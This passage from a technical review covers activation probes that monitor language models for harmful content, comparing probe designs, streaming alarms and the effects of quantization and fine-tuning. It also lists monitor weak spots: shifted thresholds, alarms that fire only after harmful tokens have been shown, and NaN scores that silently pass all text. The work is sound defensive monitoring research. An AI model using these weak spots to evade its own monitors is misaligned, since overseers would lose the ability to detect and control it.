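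The weights add up to 1 over the whole text, however, so a relevant token gets less weight as more tokens are added. Suppose $q\cdot y$ is 5 for one token and 0 for all the others. That token gets 60% of the weight among 100 others, 13% among 1,000 and 0.15% among 100,000. Kramár and colleagues also found that attention probes raised too many false alarms on long inputs. Training on long inputs to fix this raised their training costs more than tenfold, so they looked for designs that could learn from short texts and still work on long ones.

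Their MultiMax probe drops the weights and lets each head $h$ keep its highest-scoring token:

$$f = \sum_h \max_j\,(v_h\cdot y_j)$$

A brief violation now counts in full however long the text is, but so does a single misjudged token, as in Reply B. The Max of Rolling Means Attention probe is a compromise. It computes the attention-weighted average within every window of ten tokens and keeps the highest result:

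$$f = \max_t \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} e^{q\cdot y_j}\,(v\cdot y_j)}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} e^{q\cdot y_j}}$$

The token with $q\cdot y = 5$ now shares the weight with only nine neighbours and gets 94% of it. Kramár and colleagues chose this design, with ten heads, for their main comparison with language-model classifiers. They also used AlphaEvolve, Google's system for improving programs automatically, to search for a better architecture. Starting from an attention probe, it found a design that probably beat their other baselines (bootstrap probability above 0.95).

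The easiest improvement, which needs no new architecture, was to train many small neural probes from different random starting weights and keep the one that did best on validation data. Results varied considerably with the starting weights, and the selected probe also did better on the test data.

### Attention over layers as well as tokens

An attention probe can choose among layers the same way it chooses among tokens. Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026), in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, built two-stage probes. The first stage condenses each layer's token vectors into one vector, and the second condenses those layer vectors into a single vector for a linear classifier. They compared three ways of condensing the vectors.

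Pooling takes the mean or the maximum of each entry and has nothing to learn. A scoring gate learns one weight vector $w$ per layer and computes a weighted average:

$$a_i = \tanh(w\cdot x_i), \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{a_i}}{\sum_k e^{a_k}}, \qquad v = \sum_i \alpha_i x_i$$

Because tanh keeps $a_i$ between −1 and 1, no token can weigh more than $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as much as another. In a 500-token prompt, even the most relevant token gets at most 1.5% of the weight, so the gate can shift the average but can't make it depend mainly on one phrase. The third method, multi-head self-attention, doesn't have this limit. It also compares tokens with one another, as the host model's attention does, before pooling the results.

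The main test was ToxicChat, a set of about 10,000 real prompts to chatbots with labels for toxicity and attempted jailbreaks. The figures are F1 scores:

| Host | Pooling | Scoring gate | Multi-head attention |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 73.5 | 80.5 | 84.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 77.4 | 79.2 | 86.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 73.2 | 80.9 | 83.8 |

The methods rank in the same order on all three host models, and the differences exceed the variation between training runs. On WildGuardMix, a larger safety dataset, the gap on Llama-3.2-3B was smaller: pooling scored 82.8 and multi-head attention 88.6. The gap was widest for probes trained on WildGuardMix and tested on ToxicChat, where pooling fell to 53.3 and attention to 72.9.

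The source of the gain is less clear. All three probes use every layer, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of choosing tokens from the benefit of choosing layers. The attention probe also has 35 million weights, compared with about 100,000 for the gate. Meyoyan and Del Corro attribute most of the improvement to where the probe reads rather than to its size, but they didn't test a large probe on a single layer. Pooling is also a weak baseline. In tests by Sadhu and colleagues and by Chrabąszcz and colleagues, using the last token at one layer worked better than averaging over tokens, so a team that already uses the last token should expect to gain less than 11 points.

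The gate's layer weights don't settle the question either. For toxic prompts they were spread over layers 17 to 28 of Llama-3.2-3B, and for harmless ones they were concentrated on the last two layers and, to a lesser extent, the input. The spread could mean that the layers hold different evidence, or that they hold much the same evidence and favouring one makes little difference. Ermellino and colleagues' AUROC on the same model was nearly flat from the middle layers onwards, which fits the second reading. *Constitutional Classifiers++* better supports the first. Its probe, which reads all the layers of Claude Sonnet 4 at once, let through about 1.4% of attacks, and every version with fewer layers did worse.

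The extra structure also adds processing time. Without a probe, Llama-3.2-3B took 26 milliseconds to process a prompt and generate one token. It took 30 milliseconds with pooling, 31 with the gate and 40 with multi-head attention.

### A running memory

Multi-head self-attention suits a finished prompt better than a stream, because each new token has to be compared with all the earlier ones. A recurrent probe instead carries a memory of fixed size from token to token. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, use one in the Iris Cyber Probe, which watches for hacking requests and assistance in conversations with Beam, a model from the company Reflection AI. The probe reduces Beam's 5,120-entry activation to 64 features $y_t$ and feeds them to a minGRU, a simplified recurrent network with a memory $h_t$ of 128 numbers:

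$$g_t = \sigma(W_g y_t + b_g), \qquad h_t = (1-g_t)\odot h_{t-1} + g_t\odot(W_h y_t + b_h)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and a weighted sum of the entries of $h_t$ gives the token's score. The update is an EMA with the constant $\alpha$ replaced by a gate $g_t$, which depends on the current token and differs between memory entries. The gate can be large at an important token, which updates an entry, and small at later tokens, which leaves that entry nearly unchanged. If the gate stays at 0.01, the entry keeps 37% of its value after 100 tokens, whereas an EMA with $\alpha = 0.5$ keeps 0.1% after ten.

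In the refund case, the probe could in this way store the fact that the customer has had the headphones for six weeks and still have it when the chatbot makes its promise. But the host's attention may already have carried that fact into the activations at the promise, where a probe without memory can read it. Experiments are therefore needed to measure how much the probe's memory helps.

Alfano and colleagues trained several probe architectures on the same conversations and measured how well each one identifies the harmful chunks within a conversation and the conversations that contain any harm. A chunk is a distinct request, action or explanation. The scores below are AUROCs restricted to false-positive rates of up to 10% and rescaled so that 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

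| Architecture | Chunks | Conversations |
|---|---:|---:|
| minGRU | 0.884 | 0.950 |
| Self-attention over all earlier tokens | 0.871 | 0.951 |
| Small network on each token alone | 0.835 | 0.939 |
| Attention with a fixed query | 0.786 | 0.930 |

Memory clearly helps to locate harm within a conversation but adds little to detecting whether the conversation contains any. With standard errors of 0.005 to 0.008, the first two rows are hard to tell apart, and so are two other designs with memory that the team tried. With 10,000 labelled chunks, the minGRU did no better than the small network. It did better only as the number rose towards a million, so a developer with a few hundred labelled replies has no reason to start with a minGRU.

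Fixed-query attention, the design described earlier with two running sums per head, came last on chunks. A plausible explanation is that evidence from a harmful request stays in the sums permanently and can keep the score high while the host is refusing. At the setting meant to flag 5% of harmless conversations, this probe flagged 16.7% of harmless chunks, compared with 10.8% for the minGRU.

### Labels for chunks or for whole conversations

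To get labels for chunks, Alfano and colleagues had a language model divide each conversation. A judge model then worked through a fixed sequence of policy questions for each chunk, taking into account what came before it. Where the answers left both verdicts possible, the chunk stayed unlabelled and served only as context. This is far more work than giving each conversation (or "trace") one label, so the team tested whether it was worth it. They trained pairs of minGRU probes that differed only in their labels, at three learning rates. The ranges cover the three pairs, on the same scale as above:

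| Training labels | Finding harmful requests | Finding harmful assistance | Finding harmful conversations |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One per chunk | 0.889–0.900 | 0.843–0.863 | 0.939–0.947 |
| One per conversation | 0.596–0.654 | 0.614–0.624 | 0.950–0.960 |

A probe trained with one label per conversation does well in training if its score is high anywhere in a harmful conversation, and it isn't penalised for also scoring the refusal high. It is slightly better at classifying whole conversations than a probe trained with labels for chunks, but poor at locating the harm. Conversation labels take less work to produce and are the better choice if an alarm ends the session or sends it to a reviewer. A service needs chunk labels if it has to stop one reply and let the next one through.

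Even with a label for each chunk, the boundaries between harmful and harmless text are blurry. At the 5% setting, the Iris Cyber Probe flagged 0.8% of the chunks in harmless conversations but 21% of the chunks labeled harmless in harmful ones. When the researchers read some of the latter, many looked harmful, so part of that 21% is the judge's error rather than the probe's.

### More computation for hard cases

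The designs above add structure across tokens or layers. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, add it within a single vector $x$, the average of a prompt's token activations, and use it only where a simpler probe is unsure. Their probe is a polynomial:

$$P(x) = b + w\cdot x + \sum_{k=2}^{5}\sum_{r=1}^{64}\lambda_{k,r}\,(u_{k,r}\cdot x)^k$$

The first two terms are an ordinary linear probe. The terms with $k = 2$ add products of pairs of entries, which the shop's two-sided refund rule requires. Let $a$ be 1 after day 30 and −1 before, and let $p$ be 1 for a promise and −1 for a refusal. The reply breaks the policy exactly when $ap = 1$, and two squares are enough to compute that product because $(a+p)^2 - (a-p)^2 = 4ap$.

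Oldfield and colleagues train the polynomial one degree at a time. They fit the linear probe, freeze it, fit the degree-2 terms to improve on it, freeze those, and so on. The sum up to any degree is therefore a usable classifier. At inference, the probe stops adding terms once the probability of harm is outside an uncertain band, for example 0.1 to 0.9. A linear score of 3 gives a probability of 0.95, so the probe stops there. A linear score of 0.5 gives 0.62, so the probe adds the degree-2 terms. If they contribute −3, the total of −2.5 gives 0.08, and the prompt passes.

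On WildGuardMix, the full polynomial improved on the linear probe's F1 by 0.8 points with Gemma-3-27B as the host, 1.3 with GPT-OSS-20B, 1.2 with Llama-3.2-3B and less than 0.1 with Qwen3-30B. An ordinary network with hidden layers achieved anywhere from none to most of that gain, depending on the host. Stopping the polynomial's evaluation early often preserved its full accuracy with only slightly more computation than a linear probe. But a linear probe already uses almost no compute compared with its host, so stopping early saves little. Averaging over the prompt also causes the same dilution as in Reply A, which adding terms to the polynomial cannot undo.

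One advantage over a hidden layer is that the effect of each pair of entries can be calculated exactly. But for a request for instructions to build a nuclear bomb, the most influential pairs each contributed about 0.005 to a total score of 18.1, so knowing their effects does very little to help a person understand the score.

### Stopping an answer midway

A probe that scores each token can intervene while the host model is still generating, whereas a moderation model that reads finished answers can only withdraw them. *Stop Early, Spend Less* (Shu, Li and Xue, 2026) attaches a probe to one middle layer and runs it inside the generation loop, where each check takes less than a millisecond. After a new token, the software updates the combined score, compares it with the threshold, and then lets the host continue, stops it or changes what comes next. The probe reproduced most of a strong guard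 model's decisions, and the paper presents it as a fast substitute rather than a more accurate one. The probe's linear part is also a direction in the residual stream, so the software can push the activations along it to steer the answer instead of cutting it off.

Smoothing delays the alarm. If harmless tokens score −3 and harmful ones 3, a 16-token average rises above zero only at the ninth harmful token, a four-token average at the third and an EMA with $\alpha = 0.5$ at the second. A user who sees tokens as soon as the host produces them will already have read the harmful ones that came before the alarm. In their speed tests, Alfano and colleagues held back each token until its score arrived, which stops the text at the alarm but doesn't recall the tokens already released. When the host is an agent that can run commands, it often reasons about a command before issuing it, so an alarm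 during the reasoning comes in time to stop the command.

Across 2,828 harmful test conversations, the Iris Cyber Probe raised its first alarm before the first harmful chunk in 10%, within it in 56%, and after it in 28%. It raised no alarm in the remaining 6%.

An early alarm can also be wrong because later words can change what a sentence means, and no architecture removes this problem. For example, "I can give you a full refund" breaks the shop's policy, unless the host goes on to write "once my manager has approved it". The activations at "refund" can't reflect those later words. Pausing the reply for a second check, as OpenAI's classifiers can do, is therefore safer than deleting it at the first alarm.

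The threshold has to account for the number of checks, since one false alarm is enough to interrupt a session. Alfano and colleagues set their thresholds by the share of harmless conversations that raised any alarm. They used separate thresholds for requests and assistance because harmless examples of the two score differently.

### Designs in use

The probes on Google's public Gemini models look for attempts at cyber misuse. OpenAI researchers Makelov, Xu and colleagues described their company's approach in November 2026. Alfano and colleagues compare it with other published designs:

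| Probe | Computed for each token | Combined across tokens | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Constitutional Classifiers++* | Weighted sum | Rolling mean in training, EMA in service | Turn |
| Kramár and colleagues | Small network | Attention within windows, then the maximum | Conversation |
| OpenAI | Small network | Fixed-query attention with decay | Turn |
| Iris Cyber Probe | Small network | minGRU | Chunk |

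The decay in OpenAI's design makes older tokens count for less, which should reduce the lingering that hurts fixed-query attention on chunks. OpenAI also runs probes on its own staff's traffic to look for models that act against their instructions. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists these probes as "layer 0" of the monitoring system, below a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation.

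## What does quantization change in the activations?

The effect of quantization on a probe depends on how far it shifts the host model's activations and, even more, on the direction of the shift.

### Rounding four weights

Most of a language model's arithmetic consists of weighted sums. Take one with the weights (0.31, −0.12, 0.07, 0.70), and suppose the software stores each weight in 4 bits, as a whole number from −7 to 7 times a shared step. Seven steps have to reach the largest weight, so the step is 0.70/7 = 0.1, and the weights become (0.3, −0.1, 0.1, 0.7). On the input (1, 2, 1, 0.5), the output moves from 0.49 to 0.55:

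$$0.31 - 0.24 + 0.07 + 0.35 = 0.49, \qquad 0.3 - 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.35 = 0.55$$

Suppose the last weight is 7.0 instead of 0.70. The step grows to 1.0 and the other three weights round to zero, so the output no longer depends on the first three inputs. With 8 bits, the whole numbers run from −127 to 127, so the step is 7.0/127, or about 0.055, and the small weights round to roughly 0.33, −0.11 and 0.06 instead of zero. According to *When Flat Minima Fail* (2026), common 8-bit software uses this rule with a separate step for each output of a layer.

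When each small group of weights has its own scale, an outlier increases the rounding error only in its own group. *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?* (Chen, Beyer and colleagues, 2026) describes a 4-bit integer format with groups of 128 weights, while NVFP4 uses groups of 16. NVFP4 also spaces its levels unevenly, at 0, ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5, ±2, ±3, ±4 and ±6 times the scale, which leaves finer steps for small weights. On the original four weights, it would give an output of about 0.525.

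Rounding every weight to its nearest level doesn't always give the best output. Rounding 0.07 up to 0.1 gives an output of 0.55, while rounding it down to 0 gives 0.45, which is closer to the true 0.49. GPTQ makes use of this. According to *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), it adjusts weights to try to reproduce a layer's original outputs, which requires running some sample texts through the model.

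Chen and colleagues measured an error of about 9.5% of each weight matrix's overall size when rounding to the nearest level in NVFP4. In *The Illusion of Equivalency*, Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026) quantized four models at widths from 8 bits down to 2. The distribution of the attention weights stayed nearly the same from 8 to 5 bits but was heavily distorted at 3 and 2 bits.

### Weights, activations and the attention cache

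With weight-only quantization, the same text produces the same error every time, apart from tiny differences in the order of additions.

When the activations are rounded as well, the software often sets one step size per token from the largest entry, so the added error depends on that token's outliers. In *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026) measure these outliers by the crest factor, the largest entry divided by the root-mean-square of all entries (their typical size), and find values of 7 to 47. At 4 bits, any entry smaller than 1/14 of the largest rounds to zero. That cutoff is half the typical size at a crest factor of 7 and 3.4 times the typical size at 47, where almost the whole vector rounds to zero.

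A common remedy is to rotate the vector before rounding. A rotation can turn (8, 0, 0, 0) into (4, 4, 4, 4), which has the same length and no outlier, and the software can undo it afterwards. With full rotation, Sathyanarayanan and Xu's crest factors fell to between 3.5 and 3.9, so only entries below about a quarter of the typical size were rounded to zero, and the remaining error behaved much like random noise. Without rotation, the error did not behave like random noise, and it harmed the host model's ability to retrieve information from its context far more than random noise of the same size.

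Some quantization software folds a rotation into the stored weights and leaves the residual stream rotated. A probe trained on the original model would then give meaningless scores until someone applied the same rotation to the probe's weights.

NVFP4's small groups are another way to contain outliers. Chen and colleagues used the format to quantize Qwen3-32B's weights alone, its activations alone, and both together, and measured how often the model's most likely next token changed. It changed at 10.6% of positions with 4-bit weights, 10.0% with 4-bit activations and 14.4% with both.

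The attention cache is the third thing a host can quantize. It stores the vectors (keys and values) computed for earlier tokens, which the attention step reuses for later ones. In Llama-3.1-8B the cache takes about 131 KB per token at 16 bits, so a session of 100,000 tokens needs 13 GB, more than three times as much as the model's weights at 4 bits. Rounding the cache doesn't change the weights, but it changes the information each new token receives from earlier ones. Many probes read the last token, which in a long session depends on thousands of rounded entries. Chen and colleagues kept the cache at its original precision, so their figures don't include this error. Training code that processes each text in a single pass may not include it either, even if the live service quantizes its cache.

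### How the error passes through the layers

An error in an early layer stays in the residual stream, and every later layer adds its own. Let $e_\ell$ be the difference between the quantized and the original residual stream after layer $\ell$, and $\delta_\ell$ the error in what layer $\ell$ adds. Then $e_\ell = e_{\ell-1} + \delta_\ell$, and

$$\lVert e_\ell\rVert^2 = \lVert e_{\ell-1}\rVert^2 + \lVert \delta_\ell\rVert^2 + 2\,e_{\ell-1}\cdot\delta_\ell$$

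The last term determines how fast the error grows. Suppose the inherited error has length 3 and the new error has length 4. If they are perpendicular, the last term is zero and the total length is 5. If the new error points partly against the inherited one, with a cosine of −1/3, the last term is −8 and the total length is about 4.1.

Chen and colleagues found that in trained models the new error tends to oppose the inherited one. Over the first 48 of Qwen3-32B's 64 layers, the last term cancelled half of the squared error that the layers added, the same proportion as in the example. A version of the model with random weights had almost no cancellation. Its weights had the same 9.5% rounding error, but its final error, relative to the activation, was 6.7 times as large as the trained model's. To test whether the cancellation was responsible, the researchers rotated each new error in layers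 17 to 48 to be perpendicular to the inherited one, without changing its length. This nearly tripled the final relative error.

The opposition comes almost entirely from how each layer responds to an input that already contains a small error, rather than from the rounding of that layer's own weights. It appeared when weights, activations or both were quantized to 4 bits. GPTQ and AWQ produced nearly the same pattern as plain rounding.

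On web text, the quantization error at the end of Qwen3-32B was about 0.15 of the activation's length. The average over web text, Wikipedia and worked maths problems was 0.245, and the maths problems had the largest errors. Across five models and the same three kinds of text, the average was 0.147. The error is smaller for a probe in the middle of the model than for one at the end. The growth rate in the second half of Qwen3-32B implies an error of about 0.10 at mid-depth on web text.

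These averages leave out about 0.28% of token positions, or roughly three in a 1,000-token reply, where the length of the quantized activation differed from the original's by more than half at some layer. A probe that reads only the last token will rarely read one of these positions, but a probe that scores every token and keeps the maximum will regularly score them. It is not known whether they tend to raise or lower a probe's score.

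Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, also found little change inside several hosts at 4 and 8 bits. The share of feed-forward neurons that stay near zero on every text was almost the same as at 16 bits. The hosts' answers were less stable. Accuracy usually fell by 1 to 4 points, but 4-bit Llama-2-7B lost 14 points at recognising toxic comments. A drop like that would directly hurt a generative judge, but a probe on the same host wouldn't necessarily lose as much, because it doesn't depend on the final step from activations to words.

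### What reaches a linear probe

Let the probe's direction $w$ have length 1, and let the quantization error $e$ be $r$ times as long as the activation $x$. The raw score $s = w\cdot x$ then changes by

$$\hat s - s = w\cdot e = r\,\lVert x\rVert\cos\varphi$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between the error and the probe's direction. Only the part of the error that lies along $w$ counts. In $d$ dimensions there are $d$ perpendicular directions, and the squared cosines between $e$ and all of them add up to 1. If the error is spread evenly, each squared cosine averages $1/d$, so a typical cosine is $1/\sqrt d$. For $r = 0.1$ and $d = 4{,}096$,

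$$|\hat s - s| \approx \frac{r}{\sqrt d}\,\lVert x\rVert = \frac{0.1}{64}\,\lVert x\rVert \approx 0.0016\,\lVert x\rVert$$

Chen and colleagues measured the same kind of attenuation at the host's output, where the model compares its final vector with a fixed vector for each token in the vocabulary. Quantization turned the final vector by 12.5 degrees on average, but its angle to the fixed vectors changed by 0.16 degrees, about 79 times less. An evenly spread error would give a factor of 90.

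Suppose, for illustration, that violating replies score higher than acceptable ones by an average of 0.05 of the activation's length. If the scores in each class follow a bell curve and the probe's AUROC is 0.95, the standard deviation within a class is about 0.0215. Adding an independent error of 0.0016 to every score lowers the AUROC by less than 0.001. If the activation error behind that 0.0016 instead pointed straight along the probe's direction, it would move the score by 0.1, twice the gap between the classes.

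Real errors lie somewhere between these cases. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) studied the rounding noise of 16-bit arithmetic, which is much smaller than quantization error, and found that it was largest in the directions in which the activations vary most. A probe that reads one of those directions would pick up more noise than $r/\sqrt d$ suggests. Still, the calculation explains how a host's activations can move by a tenth of their length while a frozen probe, as Duan found, suffers little from quantization alone.

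### When every score moves the same way

The effect on a probe also depends on whether the error differs from text to text. Independent errors make the classes harder to separate. An error that shifts all scores equally preserves their ranking, so the AUROC stays the same, but a threshold set before quantization can then flag more or fewer texts than it did before.

Take the same bell curves, with the threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate, and move every score by half a standard deviation:

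| Shift in every score | AUROC | False-positive rate | Recall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Half a standard deviation down | 0.95 | 0.2% | 31% |
| None | 0.95 | 1.0% | 50% |
| Half a standard deviation up | 0.95 | 3.4% | 69% |

In a service with 999,000 harmless requests, the upward shift would raise false alarms from about 10,000 to 34,000. The downward shift is harder to notice because the operator sees fewer complaints while the probe misses more violations.

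In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) measured how probes with fixed thresholds perform when the host model changes. They tested new model versions and further training, not quantization. When the instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B replaced the base model, benign and harmful prompts both scored higher on a harmful-prompt probe. Its false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12% and its recall from 40% to 79%, while its AUROC fell by only 0.0058. With the next version of the instruction-tuned model, recall fell from 74% to 37% and AUROC again barely changed, from 0.978 to 0.973, so checking AUROC alone would not have flagged either update.

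A common shift in the scores explained only part of the change in false-positive rates. Among the probes whose false-positive rate had clearly changed, the shift in the average harmless score alone predicted the change to within a factor of 1.5 in 27% of cases. Including the change in the scores' spread raised this to 86%.

Quantization could cause the half-standard-deviation shift in the table only if its error were both common to most texts and aligned with the probe's direction. The shift is about 0.011 of the activation's length. Even if the whole quantization error, at $r = 0.1$, were identical for every text, its cosine with the probe's direction would have to be about 0.11, seven times the typical value for a random direction. With a typical cosine, the false-positive rate would move from 1% to about 1.2% or 0.8%. Weight-only quantization could produce a common component, because it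 alters the same weights for every text, but there is no obvious reason for rounding error to align with the probe's direction.

Training can shift activations along a probe's direction more than chance would. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral-7B on general instructions and on safety data. The average shift from general instructions had an absolute cosine of at most 0.003 with the probe's direction. For one of the safety datasets, the cosine was 0.035 to 0.046, compared with an average of 0.012 for random directions. Even a shift with a cosine of 0.046 is nearly perpendicular to the probe's direction, but after 25 training steps on that dataset, the false-positive rate at the worst layer was 21 times its target, compared with 1.6 times for general instructions.

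A shifted threshold can be corrected without new labels. Shire and Kim scored 1,000 stored harmless prompts with the updated host and reset the threshold, which brought the average false-positive rate back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. Recall then depends on how well the probe separates the classes on the new host. In the Mistral case, where the false-positive rate had risen from 1% to 15%, recall ended at 35%, slightly below the original 40%. A shop that moves its chatbot to a 4-bit host could reset its threshold the same way, using a stored set of acceptable replies.

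### Noise from number formats and batch sizes

Even an unquantized host model doesn't always produce the same activations for the same text. Computers round after additions, so the order of the additions matters. The 16-bit format bf16 keeps only eight significant binary digits, so 256 + 1 rounds back to 256. Adding 1 to 256 twice therefore gives 256, while adding the two 1s together first gives 258. Graphics cards split long sums differently depending on how many texts they process together (the batch size), and the batch size in a live service changes constantly.

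Khatri measured how batch size and the number format used for computation affect probes on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B. The formats were 32-bit, bf16 and fp16, which has finer steps than bf16 but a smaller range. The results are only a baseline for ordinary numerical noise, because Khatri did not test low-bit weights such as 4-bit or 8-bit. Changing only the batch size moved the activations by about 0.5% to 1.3% of their length in bf16 and by less than 0.2% in fp16.

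Quantization changed 0.076% of the probes' verdicts on identical prompts, or about one in 1,300. The probes classified film reviews as positive or negative and text messages as spam or not. Khatri expects safety probes to be more sensitive to quantization, because they have to work at low false-positive rates on harder cases.

Once the host begins to write, a tiny numerical difference can decide between two almost equally likely tokens, after which the two runs continue from different texts. With a different batch size in bf16, a quarter of the texts had a different token at the 20th position. Across all the changes of format and batch size, 12.9% of verdicts from probes reading that position changed where the generated texts had diverged, compared with 0.15% where they matched. Most of these changes came from the probe judging a different text. At that position 2.8% of all verdicts changed,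 but accuracy moved by only 0.3 points on average, because about as many verdicts changed in one direction as in the other. The AUROC moved by 0.05 points.

The same problem affects any comparison between a 16-bit host and its quantized version. Chen and colleagues found that 4-bit weights changed Qwen3-32B's most likely next token at 8% to 13% of positions. At 10% per token, assuming independent positions, only about one reply in eight would still be the same after 20 tokens. One version of the shop's chatbot might promise the refund while the other asks for the manager's approval, so different probe verdicts could both be correct. To measure quantization's effect on the probe itself, engineers should run the same finished texts through both hosts.

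Khatri also found one outright failure. Some of Gemma-3-4B's activations exceeded 65,504, the largest number that fp16 can represent. From the middle layer onwards, every vector the study recorded in fp16 consisted of "not a number" (NaN), the code for an invalid result. Under the usual rules of computer arithmetic, checking whether NaN exceeds a threshold always gives "false", so software that raises an alarm only for scores above the threshold would let every text through without an error message. A live probe therefore needs an explicit check for invalid scores.

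## Does a probe still work after the model is quantized?

A probe usually still works after the model is quantized, with little loss. The best evidence is a benchmark that Duan published in June 2026. Duan trained linear probes on two 16-bit models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, then applied them unchanged to updated versions of the same models. Five of the twelve updates were forms of quantization, and the other seven involved fine-tuning, meaning further training on new examples.

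Duan trained separate probes for four tasks: detecting harmful prompts, detecting personal information in otherwise similar texts, identifying high-stakes situations in texts written from templates, and separating unsafe requests from safe ones that only sound alarming (which Duan calls refusal-compliance). Each probe read the last token of the prompt at one of six layers, and Duan trained every probe five times on different parts of the training data. There were 2,520 tests, one for each combination of host, task, update, layer and training run. Gemma had no public GPTQ, AWQ or W8A8 versions, so the results for those formats come only from Qwen.

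| Update to the host | Tests | Median change in AUROC | Lost 0.05 or more | Fell below 0.70 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| INT8 or NF4 | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| GPTQ or AWQ | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| W8A8 | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged into the weights | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The last three rows are kinds of fine-tuning, explained below. Duan fixed both criteria before the full run and treated a probe with an AUROC below 0.70 as unusable. With any limit from 0.03 to 0.07 in place of 0.05, fewer than 7% of the tests on quantized hosts still count as large losses, compared with more than 35% for every kind of fine-tuning. The small effect of quantization fits the calculation in the previous section, where most of the rounding error was not along the probe's direction.

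The 840 tests on quantized hosts are not fully independent, because they involve only seven quantized hosts and the five training runs of each probe share one test set. Sixteen of the 840 showed a loss of 0.05 or more, none of them in the high-stakes task. Those sixteen could come from as few as five combinations of quantized host, task and layer. So a team with a single probe may face a small chance of having picked a layer that quantization damages, rather than a slight loss everywhere.

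### Recall at strict thresholds

Recall at the low false-positive rates a service needs can fall even when AUROC holds steady. Duan measured recall at false-positive rates of 1% and 5%, but reports it by task, with all twelve updates combined, and two thirds of those tests involve fine-tuning. Across all twelve, the high-stakes probes lost only 0.014 in median AUROC but 12 percentage points in median recall at a 1% false-positive rate. These recall figures are also rough, because a test set had at most about 150 acceptable prompts and 1% of that is one or two prompts.

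Neither this benchmark nor the other studies described below report recall at a low false-positive rate for quantization alone. The bell curves from the previous section allow an estimate, starting from a probe with an AUROC of 0.95 that caught 50% of violations at a 1% false-positive rate. At the same false-positive rate, recall would fall to about 49% if the AUROC dropped by 0.002, about 47% if it dropped by 0.006, and 30% if it dropped by 0.05. A probe on a typical quantized model would then miss a few more violations in every hundred, though real scores may have heavier tails than a bell curve.

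Even a published recall at a 1% false-positive rate would not be enough for a team that keeps its old threshold, because that recall is measured at whichever threshold gives 1% on the updated host model. The team would still have to measure the false-positive rate and recall at its old threshold.

### Tests on other quantized hosts

The clearest case of damage from quantization comes from a small model. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* tests probes that separate unsafe requests from safe requests that look similar, using Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B. The figures are changes in AUROC, in hundredths, averaged over six layers for the ordinary probe. Ranges cover the results of fine-tuning on 256 and 512 examples.

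| Host | Update | Ordinary linear probe | Anchored probe |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-3B | INT8 | −2.3 | −0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | NF4 | −3.6 | −0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | LoRA | −8.0 to −9.7 | −3.3 to −3.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | QLoRA | −9.3 to −9.8 | −3.3 to −4.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | INT8 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | NF4 | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | LoRA | −5.1 to −8.1 | −0.3 to −0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | QLoRA | −4.8 to −5.8 | −0.1 to −1.2 |

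Quantization hardly mattered on the 7B host, but on the 3B host it caused a loss that was mostly in one layer. The average loss across the six layers was 3.6 under NF4. If the other five layers had not changed, the loss in this layer would be about 22, enough to turn an excellent probe into a poor one. Under INT8, the same calculation gives a loss of about 14. An engineer who had chosen this layer by testing probes on the 16-bit host could not have seen this loss in the results.

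The anchored probe, the paper's own proposal, joins the activations of all six layers into one vector and describes each text by the angles between its vector and those of a fixed set of reference texts. It lost almost nothing under quantization, but the angles may not be the reason. A version that used angles at a single layer lost 2.6 under NF4 on the 3B host, not much less than the ordinary probe, and on the 7B host fine-tuning degraded it more than the ordinary probe in all four settings. Using six layers may instead protect the probe from one bad layer. An ordinary linear probe on the same six layers would have settled this, but the paper does not include one.

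Evidence from a larger host supports the same conclusion but is harder to interpret. *Neurofilter* (Das and Fioretto, 2026) trained linear probes to recognise requests for private information that the requester has no right to see, such as an insurance agent asking about details meant for a doctor. On Qwen2.5-32B, the probes were more than 90% accurate at all but the earliest layers, whether the host ran in NF4, at 8 bits or in bf16, and they made no errors between about layers 16 and 47. Perfect scores could hide a small loss from quantization. *Neurofilter* also doesn't specify whether the same probe was used at all three precisions or a new one was trained at each. The result does show that a linear probe can work on a 4-bit host with 32 billion parameters.

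*Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) measures the separation between classes instead of a probe's accuracy. It describes a scanner that checks whether someone has tampered with a model's safety training. Using 16 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, the scanner finds the direction between the two classes' mean activations, then divides the distance between the means along that direction by the spread within the classes. For Llama-3.1-8B, this separation was 5.67 at 16 bits and 5.42 at 4 bits. The difference means very little, because the 95% interval for the 16-bit figure runs from 4.03 to 10.30. If the scores were normally distributed, both values would correspond to an AUROC above 0.9999. The scanner computes a new direction for each model, so these figures apply to a refitted probe, not a frozen one.

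*From Latent Space to Jacobian Space* (Mosafer, 2026) tested a less stable measure, a "lens" that translates the activations of small models into words the models are likely to produce. NF4 quantization changed the lens's safety readings by more than the variation between random seeds, while 16-bit arithmetic did not.

### Why fine-tuning does more damage

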